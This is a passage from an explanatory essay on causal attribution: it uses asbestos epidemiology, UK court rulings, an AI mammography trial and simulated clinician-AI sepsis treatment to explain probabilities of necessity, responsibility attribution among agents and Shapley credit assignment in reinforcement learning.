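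| Data | Asbestos only | Smoking only | Both | Attributable to asbestos | Attributable to smoking | Average shares (asbestos, smoking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | 5.2 | 10.9 | 53.2 | 80% | 90% | 44%, 54% |
| Markowitz and colleagues | 5.2 | 10.3 | 28 | 63% | 81% | 39%, 57% |
| 17 pooled studies | 1.7 | 5.65 | 8.7 | 35% | 80% | 22%, 67% |

Asbestos's share in the first row is twice its share in the last. Greenland and Robins warn against treating attributable fractions as biological constants, because these fractions depend on how common the other causes are in the population. The attributable fraction for AI advice would likewise be small in a hospital full of specialists and larger in a clinic where few doctors know the right drug.

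### The probability of necessity

None of these figures is about a particular patient. For that, we need the probability of necessity, which puts a probability on the but-for test. It is the chance that an outcome that followed an action would not have happened without the action. In the clinic, it is the chance that a patient who recovered after the AI's advice would have stayed ill without it.

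A randomised trial can't measure this chance directly, but it does limit what the chance can be. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out the limits. If p₁ is the recovery rate with advice and p₀ is the rate without it, then the probability of necessity (PN) satisfies

max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

Suppose 80% of patients recover with advice and 50% without. The lower limit is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, and the upper limit is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. To see where these come from, divide 100 patients into four kinds according to how they would respond:

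| Kind of patient | If the advice harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50 | 30 |
| Recovers only with the advice | 30 | 50 |
| Recovers only without the advice | 0 | 20 |
| Recovers in neither case | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, 80 patients recover with the advice and 50 without it, so the trial would give the same results. Of the 80 recoveries with advice, 30 needed it in the first column and 50 in the second. Any number in between is also possible.

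Tian and Pearl prove that these limits are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more assumptions or another kind of data. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) builds on their work and narrows the limits using partial knowledge of how the variables affect each other.

The most useful assumption is that the advice never harms anyone, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. It rules out every column except the first, so the probability of necessity is exactly 37.5%, which equals the attributable fraction, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. Anyone who reads an attributable fraction as the chance that the advice made the difference for one patient is therefore assuming that the advice never harms anyone.

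That may be reasonable for a vitamin pill, but it is a strong assumption about advice. A doctor may abandon a correct choice because of a recommendation, and then a patient who would have recovered does not. Tian and Pearl provide a partial check. If the advice never harms, the recovery rate in ordinary practice, where only some patients' doctors use it, must lie between the trial's two rates, 50% and 80%. A rate of 45% or 85% would show either that the assumption is false or that the trial enrolled a different kind of patient, but a rate within the range would not prove the assumption true.

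The probability of necessity is based on the but-for test and also has its weakness. In the clinic's advice-first history, the doctor would certainly have found the drug herself, so the probability of necessity is 0, although the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts the advice as a cause. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that the measure is too crude for cases where the steps between cause and effect matter.

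### Adding records of ordinary practice

In ordinary practice people choose their treatments, whereas trials assign them at random. These choices carry information, though they are also why researchers usually distrust data from ordinary practice. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit to show how to use this information. Mr A chose to take a painkiller and died, and his family sues the manufacturer.

| Deaths per 1,000 people | Took the drug | Did not take it |
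|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 16 | 14 |
| Ordinary practice | 2 | 28 |

The trial alone puts the chance that Mr A would have survived without the drug between 12.5% and 100%. The records of ordinary practice prove the family's case, although they seem to help the manufacturer because far fewer people died among those who took the drug.

Of 2,000 people in ordinary practice, half took the drug. According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 would die if nobody took it, or 28 of the 2,000. But 28 people died in the half that did not take the drug, so nobody in the other half would have died without it. The drug therefore killed both of the people who died after taking it, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

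Tian and Pearl say they contrived these numbers to show what the method can do. Less extreme data can also change the answer. Suppose doctors at the clinic open the AI's recommendation for 50 of 100 patients, and 40 of those 50 recover. Of the 50 patients whose doctors don't open it, 40 also recover, so the advice appears to make no difference. The trial above implies that 50 of the 100 would recover if no doctor had advice. Forty of those 50 are in the group without advice, so only 10 are in the group with it. At least 30 of the 40 recoveries in the group with advice therefore needed it.

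The range for these patients is 75% to 100%, compared with 37.5% to 62.5% in the trial. The ranges differ because the trial's describes patients in general, while this one describes patients whose doctors chose to look at the advice. In this example, doctors looked at it in the harder cases. The calculation is valid only if the trial and the records cover the same kind of patient, which is often doubtful when the trial enrolls volunteers at a teaching hospital.

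### When the outcome would have come later anyway

So far, we have considered only whether a patient recovered by the end of the year. Greenland and Robins point out that a cause can also change when something happens, and that attributable fractions can miss this. They distinguish two quantities that textbooks had often treated as one. The excess fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred by a given date without the exposure. The etiologic fraction is the proportion in which the exposure played any part, including cases that it only made happen sooner.

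In their main example, 24 former military personnel develop leukaemia within 20 years of a nuclear weapons test, when 18 would have been expected to do so without the radiation. There are at least two explanations:

- The radiation brought every case forward by five years. Six people who would have become ill after the 20 years did so before the end, and the other 18 became ill earlier than they would have. Radiation played a part in all 24 cases.
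- The radiation gave six people leukaemia and had no effect on anyone else. It played a part in six cases.

The excess fraction is 25% under both explanations, but the etiologic fraction is 100% under the first and 25% under the second. Studying more people would not show which explanation is right, because both predict 24 cases with the radiation and 18 without it. Only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia could show that. If the follow-up is long enough, the excess fraction can be zero even when the etiologic fraction is 100%. For example, rabies killed everyone who developed it in the nineteenth century, but all of them would have died within 120 years anyway, so its excess fraction over that period is zero.

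The clinic's patient could be in a similar position. If the advice cured him in February and he would otherwise have recovered in June, a check after a year would show no benefit, even though the advice spared him four months of illness. Where timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the time gained or lost, for example as the average number of years of life lost. A trial can estimate the average time that AI advice saves without determining which recoveries it caused.

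### A trial of AI in breast screening

Screening works by bringing a diagnosis forward, so its benefits take time to appear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the standard procedure. In the AI group, the software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

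The main outcome was interval cancer, which means a cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI may have made no difference. Taking the two rates at face value, Tian and Pearl's limits give these answers for individual women:

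| The woman's screening and result | What one might ask | Chance that the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard screening, interval cancer | Would she have avoided it with AI? | 12% to 100% |
| AI screening, interval cancer | Would she have avoided it without AI? | 0% to 100% |
| AI screening, no interval cancer | Would she have had one without AI? | 0.02% to 0.18% |

The last range is narrow only because interval cancers are rare. Almost every woman in the trial would have avoided one under either procedure, so very little credit can go to the AI for any particular woman who did. For a woman who had an interval cancer after standard screening, the range runs from 12% to 100%, and the trial's confidence interval for the lower limit is 0% to 35%. A much larger trial would estimate the lower limit more precisely, but the upper limit would still be 100%.

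If we assume that the AI never causes harm, the first range reduces to 12%. However, the software sent some scans to one radiologist instead of two, and the second might have noticed a cancer the first missed. The trial measured the effect of this whole procedure, so it can't isolate the effect of the software's advice.

A woman whose cancer was found at an AI-supported screening might ask whether the standard procedure would have missed it. Screening found 80.5% of the known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. Using these as the recovery rates in the formula gives a chance of between 8% and 33% that the standard procedure would have missed her cancer. This range is rough because it assumes that the women with known cancers were alike in the two groups. Randomisation made the groups alike as a whole, but a more sensitive procedure may find cancers that would otherwise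 have stayed unknown throughout the trial.

### The doubling of risk in court

Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a probability of necessity above 50% would be enough to show causation. The relative risk is the rate of an outcome with an exposure divided by the rate without it. Tian and Pearl's lower limit on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/(relative risk), which is above 50% whenever the relative risk is above 2. Courts in several countries have therefore asked whether the defendant more than doubled the risk.

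In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips of the UK Supreme Court accepted the logic of this test but called a relative risk of just over 2 "a tenuous basis" for a finding about one person, because the margin is small and the studies may be unreliable. He also discussed a case in which an unidentified taxi knocks someone down in a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one. The chance that the taxi was blue seems to be 75%, but we can't infer from the number of taxis how carefully each company's drivers drive. The Supreme Court of Texas took a similar position in 1997, when it called the doubling of risk a rational requirement but not a "litmus test".

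Without confounding (hidden differences between the groups), a relative risk above 2 shows that the probability of necessity is above 50%, but a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that it is below 50%. In the example with recovery rates of 80% and 50%, the relative risk is 1.6, yet the probability that the advice was necessary for a recovery could be as high as 62.5%. If the law also counts harm that an exposure only made happen sooner, requiring a relative risk above 2 is even harder on claimants. Greenland and Robins note that using the excess fraction for this purpose is biased against claimants.

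With two exposures, the result depends on which risks a court compares. Lady Justice Smith, whose judgment the Supreme Court reviewed in *Sienkiewicz*, described cases in which a smoker with lung cancer won if the risk from asbestos was more than double the risk from smoking. By that standard, the insulation workers who smoked would lose, since asbestos alone added 47 deaths and smoking alone added 112. But asbestos raised the death rate among smokers from 123 to 602, almost five times, so they would win if the court compared smokers who were exposed to asbestos with smokers who were not. The second comparison is the right one for a but-for test, because the first treats the exposures as competing causes when most of the deaths resulted from the two together.

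### Proportionate shares

Many people who worked for several employers cannot meet the doubling test because no single employer doubled their risk. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made an exception for mesothelioma, a cancer almost always caused by asbestos. Workers could win by proving that an employer had materially increased their risk, even if nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease.

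In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords then decided how much each employer should pay. One man had breathed asbestos while working for a company that was now insolvent, while working for the defendant, and while self-employed. The judges held the defendant liable only in proportion to its contribution to his exposure, and so to his risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the damage was the risk itself, which a court can divide even though it can't divide a fatal cancer.

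Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within three months. The official notes in the Department for Constitutional Affairs' *Compensation Act 2006* (2006) explain that *Barker* left victims to trace every employer and to bear the loss when one was insolvent. Under the Act, a victim can recover full damages from any liable employer, which can then seek contributions from the others. An employer can owe the full amount even if it added little to the risk. In *Sienkiewicz*, Mrs Costello's work had raised her risk of mesothelioma only 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general environment. The trial judge rejected the claim because the risk had not doubled, but the higher courts held her employer liable for the whole loss.

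*Barker* still applies to other diseases. The Court of Appeal's *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016) concerned a smoker who died of lung cancer after working with asbestos for a series of employers. The court first asked what had caused the cancer, then whose asbestos was responsible. His total exposure had raised his risk more than fivefold, so asbestos passed the doubling test, and the court treated it as a proven cause with no discount for the remaining doubt. But the six defendant employers had each supplied between 2.5% and 10.1% of his exposure. The court refused to infer that every employer's fibres had contributed to the cancer, because contributing to the risk of a disease is different from contributing to the disease.

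The six together had supplied 35.2% of the exposure, so they paid 35.2% of the damages, £61,600 instead of £175,000. The employer responsible for 56% of the exposure was not sued. If the same exposure had given Mr Heneghan mesothelioma, he could have recovered the full amount from any one of the six.

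## A sepsis patient treated by a clinician and an AI: advice repeated over many steps

A clinician and an AI that treat a patient together for several days respond to each other, unlike Mr Heneghan's employers, who did not base their use of asbestos on one another's. The AI's next recommendation depends on how the patient reacted to the last treatment, and the clinician may override it. Changing one decision would change many later ones, so anyone testing its effect has to specify what happens to the later decisions.

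*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that neither the but-for test nor the Halpern-Pearl definition handles this well. In one of its examples, a bodyguard can put an antidote into a man's water or his wine, and it works only in the same drink as the poison. The bodyguard chooses the water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the man dies.

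The bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink lacked the antidote. But the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because it lets us hold other events at their actual values during the test. If we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the man lives. This ignores that the assassin chose the wine only because the antidote was in the water. Ranking contingencies by how normal they are makes matters worse. An assassin who is watching would not normally poison the protected drink, so the definition excludes that contingency and nothing counts as a cause of the death, not even the poisoning.

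Advice can be in the bodyguard's position. Suppose two drugs would work equally well, and an insurer that doesn't want to pay refuses whichever one the AI recommends. If we hold the refusal of that drug fixed, the patient would have been treated had the AI recommended the other one, so the recommendation counts as a cause of his going untreated.

The but-for test gives the right answer for the bodyguard, because changing his action alone would not have saved the man and changing the assassin's would have. It gives the wrong answer in another of the paper's examples, where the assassin has two chances to poison the water and uses the second only if he has not used the first. He uses the first, so to save the victim we must prevent that poisoning and also stop him from using his second chance. Under the but-for test, poisoning the water and later not poisoning it are therefore joint causes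 of the death. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, only the poisoning is a cause, which is correct.

### Keeping track of what each agent knew

The repaired definition in Triantafyllou and colleagues takes account of the information that each agent acted on. It has two steps:

1. Find a smallest set of actions that we would have to control in order to change the outcome. A set doesn't qualify if part of it would be enough.
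2. For each action in the set, ask whether the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it. If so, the action is part of the cause. If not, it is part of the contingency.

In the bodyguard example, controlling the assassin is enough, so the bodyguard's choice is not in the set. In the example where the assassin has two chances, the set contains both of his decisions. But at his second chance he would have found the water clean instead of poisoned, so his second decision belongs to the contingency, and only the first poisoning is a cause.

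In the clinic example, this definition gives the same results as the modified Halpern-Pearl version. In the two-opinions history, the doctor formed her judgement before she read the advice. Removing the advice does not change what she knew, so the advice and her judgement are jointly a cause. In the advice-first history, she would have had no recommendation without the advice, so her lack of a judgement is a contingency and the advice is a cause by itself.

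Degrees of responsibility have a similar weakness when one agent acts more than once. A common version divides the number of the agent's actions in a cause by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. An assassin who would never have tried again gets a responsibility of 1. Planning a second attempt would lower this to 1/2, even though he intended to do more wrong, because the contingency would then include that attempt.

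The revised formula removes the agent's own actions from the contingency:

m/(k − w)

Here m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause, k is the number of actions in the cause and contingency together, and w is the number of the agent's actions in the contingency. Both assassins now get 1. The rule then takes a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, whereas Chockler and Halpern used only the cause that gave the highest degree. An agent who could have changed the outcome in many ways therefore gets more responsibility than one who could have changed it in only one way. Under the repaired definition, the recovery at the clinic has two causes, the patient's adherence and one that involves the advice. If the two causes have equal weight, the patient gets 1/2 and the advice gets 1/4 in both histories.

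The change applies only to an agent's own backups. The fact that an AI would have repeated a harmful recommendation the next day no longer lowers its degree of responsibility. But a vendor could still lower the degree by supplying two programs that count as separate agents, each of which would make the mistake if the other didn't. Both programs would then have a lower degree.

To see how much the corrections matter, Triantafyllou and colleagues used Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for a prize card in each round. Two programs played as partners against another pair, and the researchers looked for what caused the partners to fail to win in 250 games. In a six-round game the partners make 12 bids. In at least half of those games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counted as causes two or more bids for which the player would have had different information, and the but-for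 test counted three or more such bids.

The largest change that correcting such errors made to the partners' degrees of responsibility in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on how responsibility was calculated. These figures add the changes for both partners, so they can exceed 100%. Typical changes were smaller. One correction, which removes causes with superfluous parts, altered Chockler and Halpern's own measure in only one of 250 games.

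The choice of weights also mattered. In one five-round game that ended 0–0, the repaired definition gave 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative and a contingency. Most of the responsibility moved from one partner to the other as the calculation included more of these details.

### One decision at step 10

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulated patient with sepsis whom a clinician and an AI treat for up to 20 rounds. The simulator comes from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019). It describes the patient by his heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose levels, and whether he has diabetes. In each round the AI picks one of eight combinations of antibiotics,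 vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. The patient gets that treatment unless the clinician overrides it. Treatment succeeds if he survives all 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

The clinician is a program too. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues built this two-agent version in *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023). They calculated the clinician's treatment choices from the simulator's true probabilities, and the AI's from slightly wrong ones that overstate how well antibiotics work and understate how well vasopressors work. The AI therefore recommends vasopressors less often than the clinician would choose them.

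At step 10 the AI recommends antibiotics and ventilation, the clinician accepts, and the treatment later fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors instead of ventilation, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success.

This figure is the total counterfactual effect of the override. In general, it is the expected outcome in this very case if the action had been different, minus the actual outcome:

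E[Y if the action is changed | the record] − Y

Counting failure as 0 and success as 1, the effect is 0.82 − 0 = 0.82. To estimate it, the researchers drew 100 sets of background conditions that matched the patient's record, changed the clinician's action in each, and ran the simulation forward. The result is a probability of necessity for one patient, based on his whole record rather than group rates.

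The 82% needs two qualifications. In the 2023 set-up, which the later paper closely follows, success in such a calculation means only that the patient would not have died at the step when he actually did, and he might have died later. The calculation also uses everything that happened after step 10, which the clinician could not have known when deciding, so an action with a large total effect in hindsight can still have been a reasonable choice.

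### Separating the patient's response from later decisions

The override could have helped through the patient's physical response to vasopressors, and through the different decisions the clinician and the AI would then have made as the patient's condition changed. To separate these two effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues add an imaginary run in which the patient gets the original treatment at step 10, but the clinician and the AI afterwards act as they would have if the override had happened.

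| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | As they actually were | 0 |
| Original | As they would have been after the override | 0.374 |
| Override | As they would have been after the override | 0.820 |

The total agent-specific effect, the part that passes through later decisions, is 0.374, or 45.6% of the whole effect of 0.820. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, passes through the patient's condition.

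No hospital could carry out the middle run, because the patient in it receives treatments that the clinician and the AI would have chosen for someone in a different condition. The run isolates one route, like holding Billy's stone in mid-air while testing Suzy's throw.

The two parts add up exactly, but so would the two parts from a different order, in which the patient first gets the override treatment while all later decisions stay as they were, and then the decisions are allowed to change. The order matters when some of the benefit needs both changes, as many of the lung cancers needed both asbestos and smoking. In the published order, all of that shared benefit counts as part of the patient's response.

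The two orders give quite different descriptions of the clinic's advice-first history. If the AI had been silent, the doctor would have worked out the treatment, so the total effect of silence is 0.

| Order of changes | Effect of silence on the treatment itself | Effect of the doctor's response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's response first (published order) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence first | −1 | +1 | 0 |

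In the published order, adding the doctor's judgement to the advice and then removing the advice changes nothing at either step. In the other order, the AI's silence prevents the patient's recovery, and the doctor's response restores it. The second order describes the history better and also distinguishes it from the two-opinions history, where both parts are 0 in either order. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that their formula can be viewed as an extension of Judea Pearl's established formula for separating direct from indirect effects. That is a point in its favour, but it doesn't make 45.6% the only defensible figure.

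### How the clinician gets 73.5% of the blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the 0.374 that passes through later decisions between the clinician and the AI. The worth of a coalition is its agent-specific effect. To find the AI's effect, for example, one gives the patient the original treatment at step 10, lets the AI act afterwards as it would have after the override, and makes the clinician repeat the actual decisions. Each participant's share is its average contribution over the two possible orders, as before.

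The larger share goes to the AI. The paper's later figure of 73.5% for the clinician's blame implies this division:

| Route by which the override would have helped | Effect | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's condition | 0.446 | 54.4% |
| The AI's later recommendations | about 0.217 | 26.5% |
| The clinician's later decisions | about 0.157 | 19.1% |
| Total | 0.820 | 100% |

The clinician's blame depends on what they could have predicted. Clinicians should know how a treatment is likely to affect a patient and what they would do next. But a clinician who has never used this version of the AI may have no idea how it would respond to the patient's new condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore leave the AI's 26.5% out of the clinician's blame for the decision, which reduces it to 73.5%.

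This is a sensible way to excuse someone for effects that they could not foresee. The other 26.5% is only a deduction from the clinician's blame, so it doesn't pass to the AI. The calculation also doesn't measure the AI's responsibility for recommending ventilation at step 10, because it starts with the clinician's decision to accept. It could equally start with the AI's recommendation. If the AI had recommended vasopressors and the clinician had accepted, the patient would have received the same treatment as after the override, with the same 82% chance of success. The recommendation and its acceptance would each have a total effect of 0.82, and the method doesn't divide the failure between them.

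The AI's share also depends on who gives the order. Triantafyllou and colleagues show why in another experiment, where two programs carry objects across a grid and a large language model tells them what to fetch and where to take it. When the researchers made one carrier pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model sent that carrier to a different destination. The language model's Shapley share was still zero, because an instruction changes nothing on the grid until a carrier acts on it.

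The sepsis AI gets a share only because, by default, the patient receives the treatment it selects. If the clinician had to enter every order and the AI could only advise, the AI's later recommendations would get nothing and the clinician's decisions would get the whole 45.6%, even if the treatments were exactly the same. By the same reasoning about foresight, the clinician's blame would rise from 73.5% to 100%. This use of the Shapley value therefore gives no share to an adviser who can only advise, however closely the other person follows the advice.

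### Six hundred failed treatments

Triantafyllou and colleagues also ran a larger test on 600 failed treatments. Among the alternative actions the clinician or the AI could have taken, they kept the 8,728 with a total counterfactual effect of at least 0.8. That is an average of more than 14 per failed treatment, although some are alternatives at the same step. If each is a missed chance to save the patient, the missed chances in one case add up to many times the single failure.

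For each alternative, the researchers measured the effect that passed through the clinician's later decisions alone, through the AI's alone, and through both together. The two separate effects did not add up to the joint effect, with a gap of up to 95%. Shapley shares always sum to the joint effect by definition.

The test also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. As trust rose, the clinician overrode the AI less often, and the clinician's share of the effect fell while the AI's rose. A clinician who accepted everything had a share of zero. These results are a useful check that the agent-based measure behaves as intended. A rival measure in the 2023 paper, which follows causal paths instead of agents, could give the clinician a positive share even under complete trust. But the zero from the agent-based measure mostly reflects how it works, since a clinician who accepts everything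 makes no later decisions through which an effect could pass. The calculation leaves out the decision to accept everything, for which a hospital might reasonably blame the clinician.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found in the 2023 study that, at a moderately high level of trust, much of the benefit of a different recommendation could still come from the clinician. Of the recommendations that would have had a total effect above 0.8, almost 40% would have had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician's responses alone. This matters for judging the quality of the AI's medical advice, because a recommendation can look much better than the one the AI gave mainly because it would have led the clinician to act differently later.

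The part of the effect that passes through the patient's condition can be broken down by time. For the patient at step 10, step 13 mattered most. If we knew what condition he would have been in then, we could estimate this part of the effect with almost no uncertainty, while knowing his condition at an earlier step would help much less. The researchers found that across 437 of the alternative actions, usually only a few moments mattered much. An investigator who could identify those moments would not have to reconstruct the whole alternative course of treatment equally well.

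### Different models that fit the same data

All of these figures depend on how a patient's luck would have carried over to a different treatment. The simulator gives the probability of each change in his condition, but these probabilities don't determine how luck carries over. Trial data don't determine it either, as Tian and Pearl's limits showed, and here the problem arises again in every round.

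Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example that we can read as a patient with three possible conditions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. From condition 0, he has a 30% chance of staying there, a 40% chance of moving to 1 and a 30% chance of moving to 2. From condition 1, he has a 40% chance of moving to 0 and a 60% chance of moving to 2. The record shows him moving from 0 to 1. If an earlier decision had put him in condition 1 instead of 0, where would he have moved?

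The sepsis study answers such questions by assuming noise monotonicity. This assumption treats the patient's luck in each round as a single number and puts his possible conditions in some order. For any given treatment and previous condition, a higher number never leads to an earlier condition in that order. For example, if the order is 0, 1, 2, and the patient starts in condition 0, the lowest 30% of luck might keep him there and the next 40% move him to 1. If he moved to 1, his luck was between the 30th and 70th percentiles. If he had started in condition 1 instead, luck below the 40th percentile would have led to 0 and the rest to 2. A quarter of his possible range is below the 40th percentile, so he would have had a 25% chance of going to 0 and a 75% chance of going to 2.

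Other assumptions give other answers, and so does the same assumption with a different order:

| Assumption | Chance of condition 0 | Chance of condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits the probabilities, nothing more | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Oberst and Sontag's Gumbel-max model | 35% | 65% |
| Lally and colleagues' assumptions | 40% | 60% |
| Noise monotonicity, order 0, 1, 2 | 25% | 75% |
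| Noise monotonicity, order 1, 0, 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Noise monotonicity, order 0, 2, 1 | 0% | 100% |

Every row fits the data perfectly. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that for any order, some model with noise monotonicity will reproduce the observed probabilities. Collecting more records therefore cannot reveal whether the assumption is false or which order is right. When there are only two possible outcomes, noise monotonicity implies Tian and Pearl's assumption that a treatment harms no one, or that it helps no one. When there are many possible conditions, someone must choose how to order them. It is hard to say whether a patient with low oxygen and normal blood pressure should come before or after one with normal oxygen and low blood pressure.

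The Gumbel-max model, which the card-game study used, relies on a different assumption, counterfactual stability, under which what happened would have happened anyway unless the change made some other result relatively more likely. Lally and colleagues think this isn't enough. In their example, the patient could have moved to condition 2 but didn't, yet the model raises the chance of condition 2 from 60% to 65% in the alternative world. They add the rule that a result that was possible but did not happen cannot become more likely than usual. In this example, the rule leaves only 40% and 60%. It is plausible, but it is also an assumption about events that nobody observes.

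Lally and colleagues' approach generally gives a range that covers every model consistent with their assumptions. Without those assumptions, the range is often 0% to 100% at a single step, and the uncertainty grows over many steps. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that investigators often can't justify the assumptions behind a single figure, and suggest that their method could use ranges instead.

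### How far the tests of robustness go

To test how much their results depended on their choices, the researchers repeated the larger sepsis test with 10 different sets of random draws, and the estimates varied little. They also tried five other randomly chosen orders, and the average shares followed much the same pattern each time.

These results support the general findings, such as the change in shares as trust rises. They are weaker evidence about the patient at step 10, because an average over thousands of actions can stay the same while the figures for individual patients change, and the tests with other orders did not cover the 73.5% figure. All six orders also assume noise monotonicity, so the tests don't show what would happen without it.

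A test in the 2023 paper was less reassuring. Six programs moved through a network with the goal of spreading evenly across its exits. The researchers built this environment, so they knew its causal model and could compare their estimates with the correct values. Using the wrong order could cause substantial errors, although exactly reversing the right order did little harm. Small errors about how the programs made decisions mattered less. The sepsis simulator doesn't allow this comparison because it supplies probabilities without a causal model.

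### What hospital records would lack

A real hospital would not know the probabilities either. It would have to estimate them from past patients, few of whom would have been in the same condition and received the same treatment. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example in which a sepsis patient's dose is changed. Under the best estimate of the probabilities, the change would have prevented the bad outcome. But the same records may support slightly different probabilities, under which the patient would have done badly whatever the dose at that step.

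The method looks for the smallest set of changed decisions that would have led to a better result under every model consistent with the records and its assumptions. This is more cautious than assigning each decision a share of the outcome. Sometimes it will show that no single change would certainly have been enough.

Records may also omit a clinician's reason for overriding the AI, such as the patient looking grey or confused. Patients whose clinicians override the AI would then be sicker than their records suggest, and the override would look worse than it was. Triantafyllou and colleagues left such hidden influences to future work. Their method also assumes that, given a patient's recorded condition and treatment, the chance influences on his response in one round are unrelated to those in the next. An undiagnosed heart problem could violate this assumption by making a patient respond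 badly in round after round.

Even a complete record of treatments and conditions may not reveal enough about the background conditions to calculate degrees of responsibility accurately. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, used three card games to test a faster way to calculate these degrees. When they could not work out the background conditions exactly, it was sometimes impossible to approximate the correct degrees well, even with unlimited computing power.

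An investigator would also need to know how the AI and the clinician would each have reacted to a patient in a different condition. This may be fairly easy for the AI if the hospital has kept the same version of the software and can run it on altered notes. The clinician's reactions are harder to reconstruct, because the investigator has to infer them from past decisions or rely on an account the clinician gives after the patient has died. As at the clinic, it would help to have a record of what the clinician thought before each recommendation and the reason for each override.

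## A reward at the end of a long run: separating skill from luck

The sepsis study looked back at treatments that had already failed. A program that learns by trial and error has to look back after every attempt, successful or not, to work out which actions to repeat. This is the credit assignment problem, and it is hard when the only reward comes after many choices.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates the problem with a short game. The program's first move takes it down one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last move decides the reward, with one choice earning 1 and the other earning 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward and the last move has no effect. At first the program chooses at random, so it earns 1 half the time on either branch.

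Suppose it wins once on each branch. The simplest learning methods give the whole reward to every action in the run, so the pointless last move on the luck branch gets as much credit as the winning move on the skill branch. This error cancels out over thousands of runs, because the same pointless move also comes before losses, but it slows learning. Many methods also reduce an action's credit the further it is from the reward. At 1% per step, the first of 100 actions gets 37% as much credit as the last, even if the first action decided the outcome.

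Another common measure is the advantage, which is the average reward after an action minus the average reward from the position before it. It correctly gives nothing to the last move on the luck branch and 1/2 to the winning move on the skill branch. But it gives the first move nothing in either run, because a program that plays at random does equally well on both branches. In the skill run, the first move made the winning last move possible, and the advantage doesn't count this.

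Some methods are designed to learn which steps should get credit. RUDDER trains a network to predict the final reward and credits each step with the change in the prediction. A lucky toss raises the prediction, so the action at that step can get credit for the luck. Hindsight methods compare how likely an action was when it was taken with how likely it is given the ending. Li and colleagues report that one such method fails in this game because both branches end in the same state.

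### Replaying the run with other actions

Their own method replays the recorded run in a simulator:

1. Choose a set of steps. At each one, replace the recorded action with one drawn from a baseline policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions).
2. Replay the run from the start. While the replay is in the same state as the recording and takes the same action, keep the recorded result, including any chance events. Otherwise, simulate a new result.
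3. At steps outside the set, keep the recorded action if the replay is still in the recorded state. If it isn't, let the program's own policy choose.
4. Subtract the replay's reward from the recorded reward. The difference is the joint contribution of the replaced actions.
5. Do this for other sets of steps, and combine the differences with Shapley weights.

During training, the baseline is the program's own current policy, which in the game still means choosing at random. In the winning run on the skill branch, the replays give these results:

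| Moves replaced | Average reward in the replay | Difference from the recorded 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Last | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the first move is replaced at random, the replacement is the same move half the time, and the program still wins. Otherwise the program enters the luck branch and wins half the time, so its overall chance of winning is 3/4. Averaging each move's contribution over the two orders in which the moves can be added gives 1/8 to the first move and 3/8 to the last. The credits add up to 1/2, which is how much more reward this run earned than a random run earns on average.

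For the winning run on the luck branch, suppose the coin lands as soon as the program enters the branch. The methods then compare as follows:

| Method | Skill run, first move | Skill run, last move | Lucky run, first move | Lucky run, last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reward to every action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual Shapley credit | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |

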